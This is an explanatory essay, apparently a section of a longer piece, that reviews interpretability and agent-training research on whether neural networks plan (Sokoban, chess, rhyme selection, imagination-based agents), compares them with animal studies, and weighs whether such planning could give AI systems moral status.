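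Taufeeque and colleagues also built a level with two equally good routes for a box, one going down then right, the other right then down. The network represented both at first, but within a few steps the slightly stronger representation suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions inhibited each other, both routes stayed active. This is good evidence that the network can represent two options at once and that competition between them determines which one it takes.

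The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects the box to the target first. If a route grows by one square at each end in every round of processing, a six-square route is complete after three rounds and a ten-square route after five, by which time the network has already settled on the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the network take the longer route. The network doesn't seem to calculate a payoff for each route. Every move reduced its reward by 0.1 during training, so a longer route was worth less, but the activations along a longer route are no weaker.

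They compare the activations to a value function because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. This is a limited kind of evaluation, because all the targets in Sokoban are equally good and the network never has to rank one result above another.

A version of the devaluation test could show whether such a network can do this. Researchers could train it with red and blue targets, tell it at the start of each level how much each colour is worth, and find the activations that represent those values. They could then swap the values in those activations after the network had formed its routes but before it moved. A network that evaluates outcomes separately should switch to the other target without further training.

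### Look-ahead that the chess network overrules

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, combines a network that suggests moves with a program that searches through their consequences. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search program in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They gave it puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking about later moves, and replaced its activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly different board position. Replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move.

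*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several possible sequences of moves. This supports the claim that the network represents options, but it could process several sequences without ranking them by their results.

The network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. The network solved 23,601 puzzles under the same selection criteria, so these failures are not rare.

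The network still looked ahead in the puzzles it failed. In 61.6% of them, blocking the single link that carries information from the second move's landing square to the first's had a larger effect than blocking all 4,095 other links in the same part of the network. But the winning move usually involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favour safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. With the same change, it solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so caution is sometimes useful even in puzzles that often reward sacrifices.

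The network also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of the failed puzzles, it estimated a higher chance after the winning move than after the move the network chose. But the researchers got these estimates by entering each resulting position into the network, so the results don't show that the network compares the positions when it suggests a move. The full engine does compare them, because its search program tries moves and uses the estimates to decide which to explore further. With enough search, the engine finds the winning moves that the network alone rejects.

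A correct prediction doesn't control the choice, as with the brain-damaged patients who kept choosing from bad decks of cards. So a wrong move is weak evidence that a system can't look ahead, just as a rat's continued lever pressing is weak evidence that it doesn't know what the lever produces.

Good play is equally weak evidence that a system does look ahead. Sandmann and colleagues mention a chess network that learned from another engine's ratings of positions and plays without a search program. We can't tell from its strength whether it searches internally. They also cite evidence that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a general procedure.

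### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line comparing his hunger to a starving rabbit's. Before the model began that line, the researchers found representations of two candidate last words, "rabbit" and "habit". Changing the "rabbit" representation changed both the last word and the words leading up to it.

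Hanna and Ameisen use this result to define planning in language models. The model's representation of a future word must cause it to write that word and, before that, to write something that makes the word fit. They looked for both effects in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training.

In an easy test, models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", which requires "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The largest model usually wrote "an", and suppressing its representation of "accountant" made it less likely to do so. The smallest models always wrote "a".

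Couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen changed the representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't help set it up. With its last word removed, the altered line made that rhyme no more likely than the original line did. These models seem to select a sound in advance, then a word that fits it when they reach the end of the line.

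Size may explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku did better, since planning increased with size among the Qwen models, but Hanna and Ameisen tested only one family. Training may also matter. While a language model learns to predict existing text, it always receives the correct next word, even if it would have written "a" where the text has "an", so it doesn't have to deal with the results of its own mistakes as an animal does. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training in which models learn from their own output may do more to encourage planning.

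A planned rhyme is closer to a goal than to a prediction of what would follow from each option. In this respect it resembles the theta sweeps that point towards a remembered food source. The model may represent two possible rhymes at once, but the experiments don't show that it determines which would make the better line.

### Agents trained to imagine

Some researchers train agents to simulate the future explicitly. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a model that proposes a move, generates an image of the board that would result, and uses that image to choose its next move. After training on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes, it solved 40% of puzzles with four boxes when it saw the real board only once every five moves. A version of the model trained to give moves without images solved 2%.

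To check that the images mattered, the researchers replaced them with plain grey ones, and success fell to 1%. Copies of the last real board reduced it to 0%, while accurate images raised it to 43%. The grey images might have disrupted the model because they were unfamiliar, but the improvement with accurate images makes this less likely. In the game Pacman, accurate images raised success from 37% to 81%. So Agima's outcome predictions affect what it does.

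The benefit of considering alternatives was less consistent. One version simulated two complete plans before choosing between them. In puzzles where a mistake shows up only later, this raised success from 22% to 60% with two boxes and from 39% to 48% with three, but lowered it from 27% to 24% with four. Another version tested single alternative moves along its main plan. At critical forks in four-box puzzles, this raised success from 22% to 32%, but it slightly reduced success with two boxes.

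The researchers then rewarded the two-plan version for solving puzzles, without telling it when to consider a second plan. Before this training, when it considered a second plan, the first had failed in only 32% of cases. Afterwards, the first had failed in every case. The system had learned to accept the first plan that it predicted would work. Considering another would have taken more effort without earning more reward, because every solution earned the same amount. To train it to compare two successful plans, the researchers would have to reward some solutions more than others.

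Language agents can also write their simulations in words. Vicarious trial and error inspired *Dyna-Mind* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers let an agent try several sequences of actions in the real environment, score each sequence, and turn the results into a written comparison that ends with a choice. They then train a model to produce such comparisons itself. The text contains options, outcome predictions and evaluations, but showing that the model relies on them would require altering the text and checking whether the action changes.

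An agent can also learn when to simulate. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to decide at each turn whether to make a plan, continue with an old one or act immediately. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray posed the same problem about rats. Further training with rewards made the plans 22.8% longer on average but raised the share of turns with planning by only 2.0 percentage points.

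The foraging agent DreamerV2 simulates futures for a different purpose, to improve its policy during training. Fonseca and colleagues turned its predictions back into images, which reproduced the layout of the patches and the way a patch darkened as its food ran out. The agent also assigned a value to each simulated state. But the researchers didn't tune any of the agents' settings, and one of the two model-free agents failed to learn the task, so the model-free agents might have done better with tuning.

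### Networks beside animals

The three parts appear in different combinations in these systems:

| System | Options | Outcome predictions | Evaluation | Does it compare alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Routes for the player and boxes | Where moves would take them | Mainly whether a route connects | Two routes compete until one wins |
| Chess network without search | Moves, probably in several sequences | Later moves and positions | Estimates the chance of winning, but may not use this to choose | Unclear |
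| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two candidate rhymes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Agima | Moves or whole plans | Images of later boards | Whether a plan will succeed | Yes, but after reward training it often stops at one plan |
| DreamerV2 | Not tested at the moment of choice | Images and rewards | Values of imagined states | Not tested |

The evidence that a represented plan causes an action is stronger for the Sokoban network than for rats. Researchers have written a route of their choosing into the network, and the network then followed it. No one has shown a comparable effect in rats, such as making a rat turn right by replacing a neural sweep down the left arm of a maze with one down the right arm.

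The evidence that rats evaluate outcomes is stronger than the evidence that these networks do. Adams and Dickinson changed only what a food was worth to rats, and the rats' lever pressing changed with it. The Sokoban and chess experiments changed routes, squares and preferences for safety, but didn't separately change how good an outcome was, so they can't show that the networks combine a prediction with a value as the rats did.

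The competing routes in the Sokoban network also don't show that it marks possibilities as mutually exclusive. Its connections stop it from following both routes, but that doesn't require it to represent that only one can happen. Agima tries another plan only after the first fails, which resembles the single guesses that Leahy and Carey attribute to apes and young children. Unlike an ape that reaches under an empty cup, Agima can detect its mistake before it acts.

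### Could planning give a system moral status?

Some philosophers think that a system's agency could matter morally. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues consider two ways an AI system might deserve moral consideration for its own sake. It might be conscious, or it might be robustly agentic, which roughly means that it pursues goals through its own beliefs, desires and intentions.

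The argument from agency has three premises: robust agency is enough for moral status, certain forms of planning and reasoning are enough for robust agency, and some AI systems will soon plan and reason in those ways. Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that the chance that all three are true is high enough for AI companies to start preparing. For example, someone who gave the first premise a 20% chance, and each of the others a 50% chance if the preceding ones were true, would put the chance of all three at 5%.

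In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems that learn from reward can meet the conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that also use a model of their environment to search ahead may act for reasons. The Sokoban network is a difficult case for this distinction. Its training was model-free, but it learned part of such a model anyway, so we can't tell which kind of agent a system is just from how it was trained.

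One objection is that a system that plans but feels nothing can't be harmed. A chess engine searches through millions of positions, but losing a game doesn't seem to be bad for it. If nothing matters to the engine, blocking its plans doesn't wrong it.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reply in *AI Wellbeing* that some AI systems could have wellbeing without being conscious. On one common theory, a life goes well to the extent that the individual gets what it wants. If an AI system has real desires, its life could then go better or worse even if it feels nothing. Suppose a woman lost the ability to feel pleasure or pain but still wanted to finish her book. It would be wrong to burn the manuscript, which gives some support for separating welfare from pleasure. However, she is still conscious, so the example doesn't show that desires would matter in a system with no experience.

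The reply also depends on what counts as a desire. If acting to bring about a result is enough, a heater that keeps a greenhouse warm has one. The Sokoban network would meet a stricter standard that requires planning a route to the result, but few people would think it wrong to switch the network off in the middle of a puzzle. Defenders of the argument from agency can answer that robust agency requires more, such as goals that the system can reflect on and revise.

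That is a reasonable answer, but it means that finding a plan inside a network does little to establish moral status, even if robust agency is enough for it. Evidence about how the system evaluates outcomes would be more relevant. Researchers could look for lasting values that a system applies to many kinds of outcome, and test whether changing one alters its plans in tasks it has never seen. Even a clear positive result wouldn't show that the system feels anything, so it would matter morally only if desires can matter without being felt.
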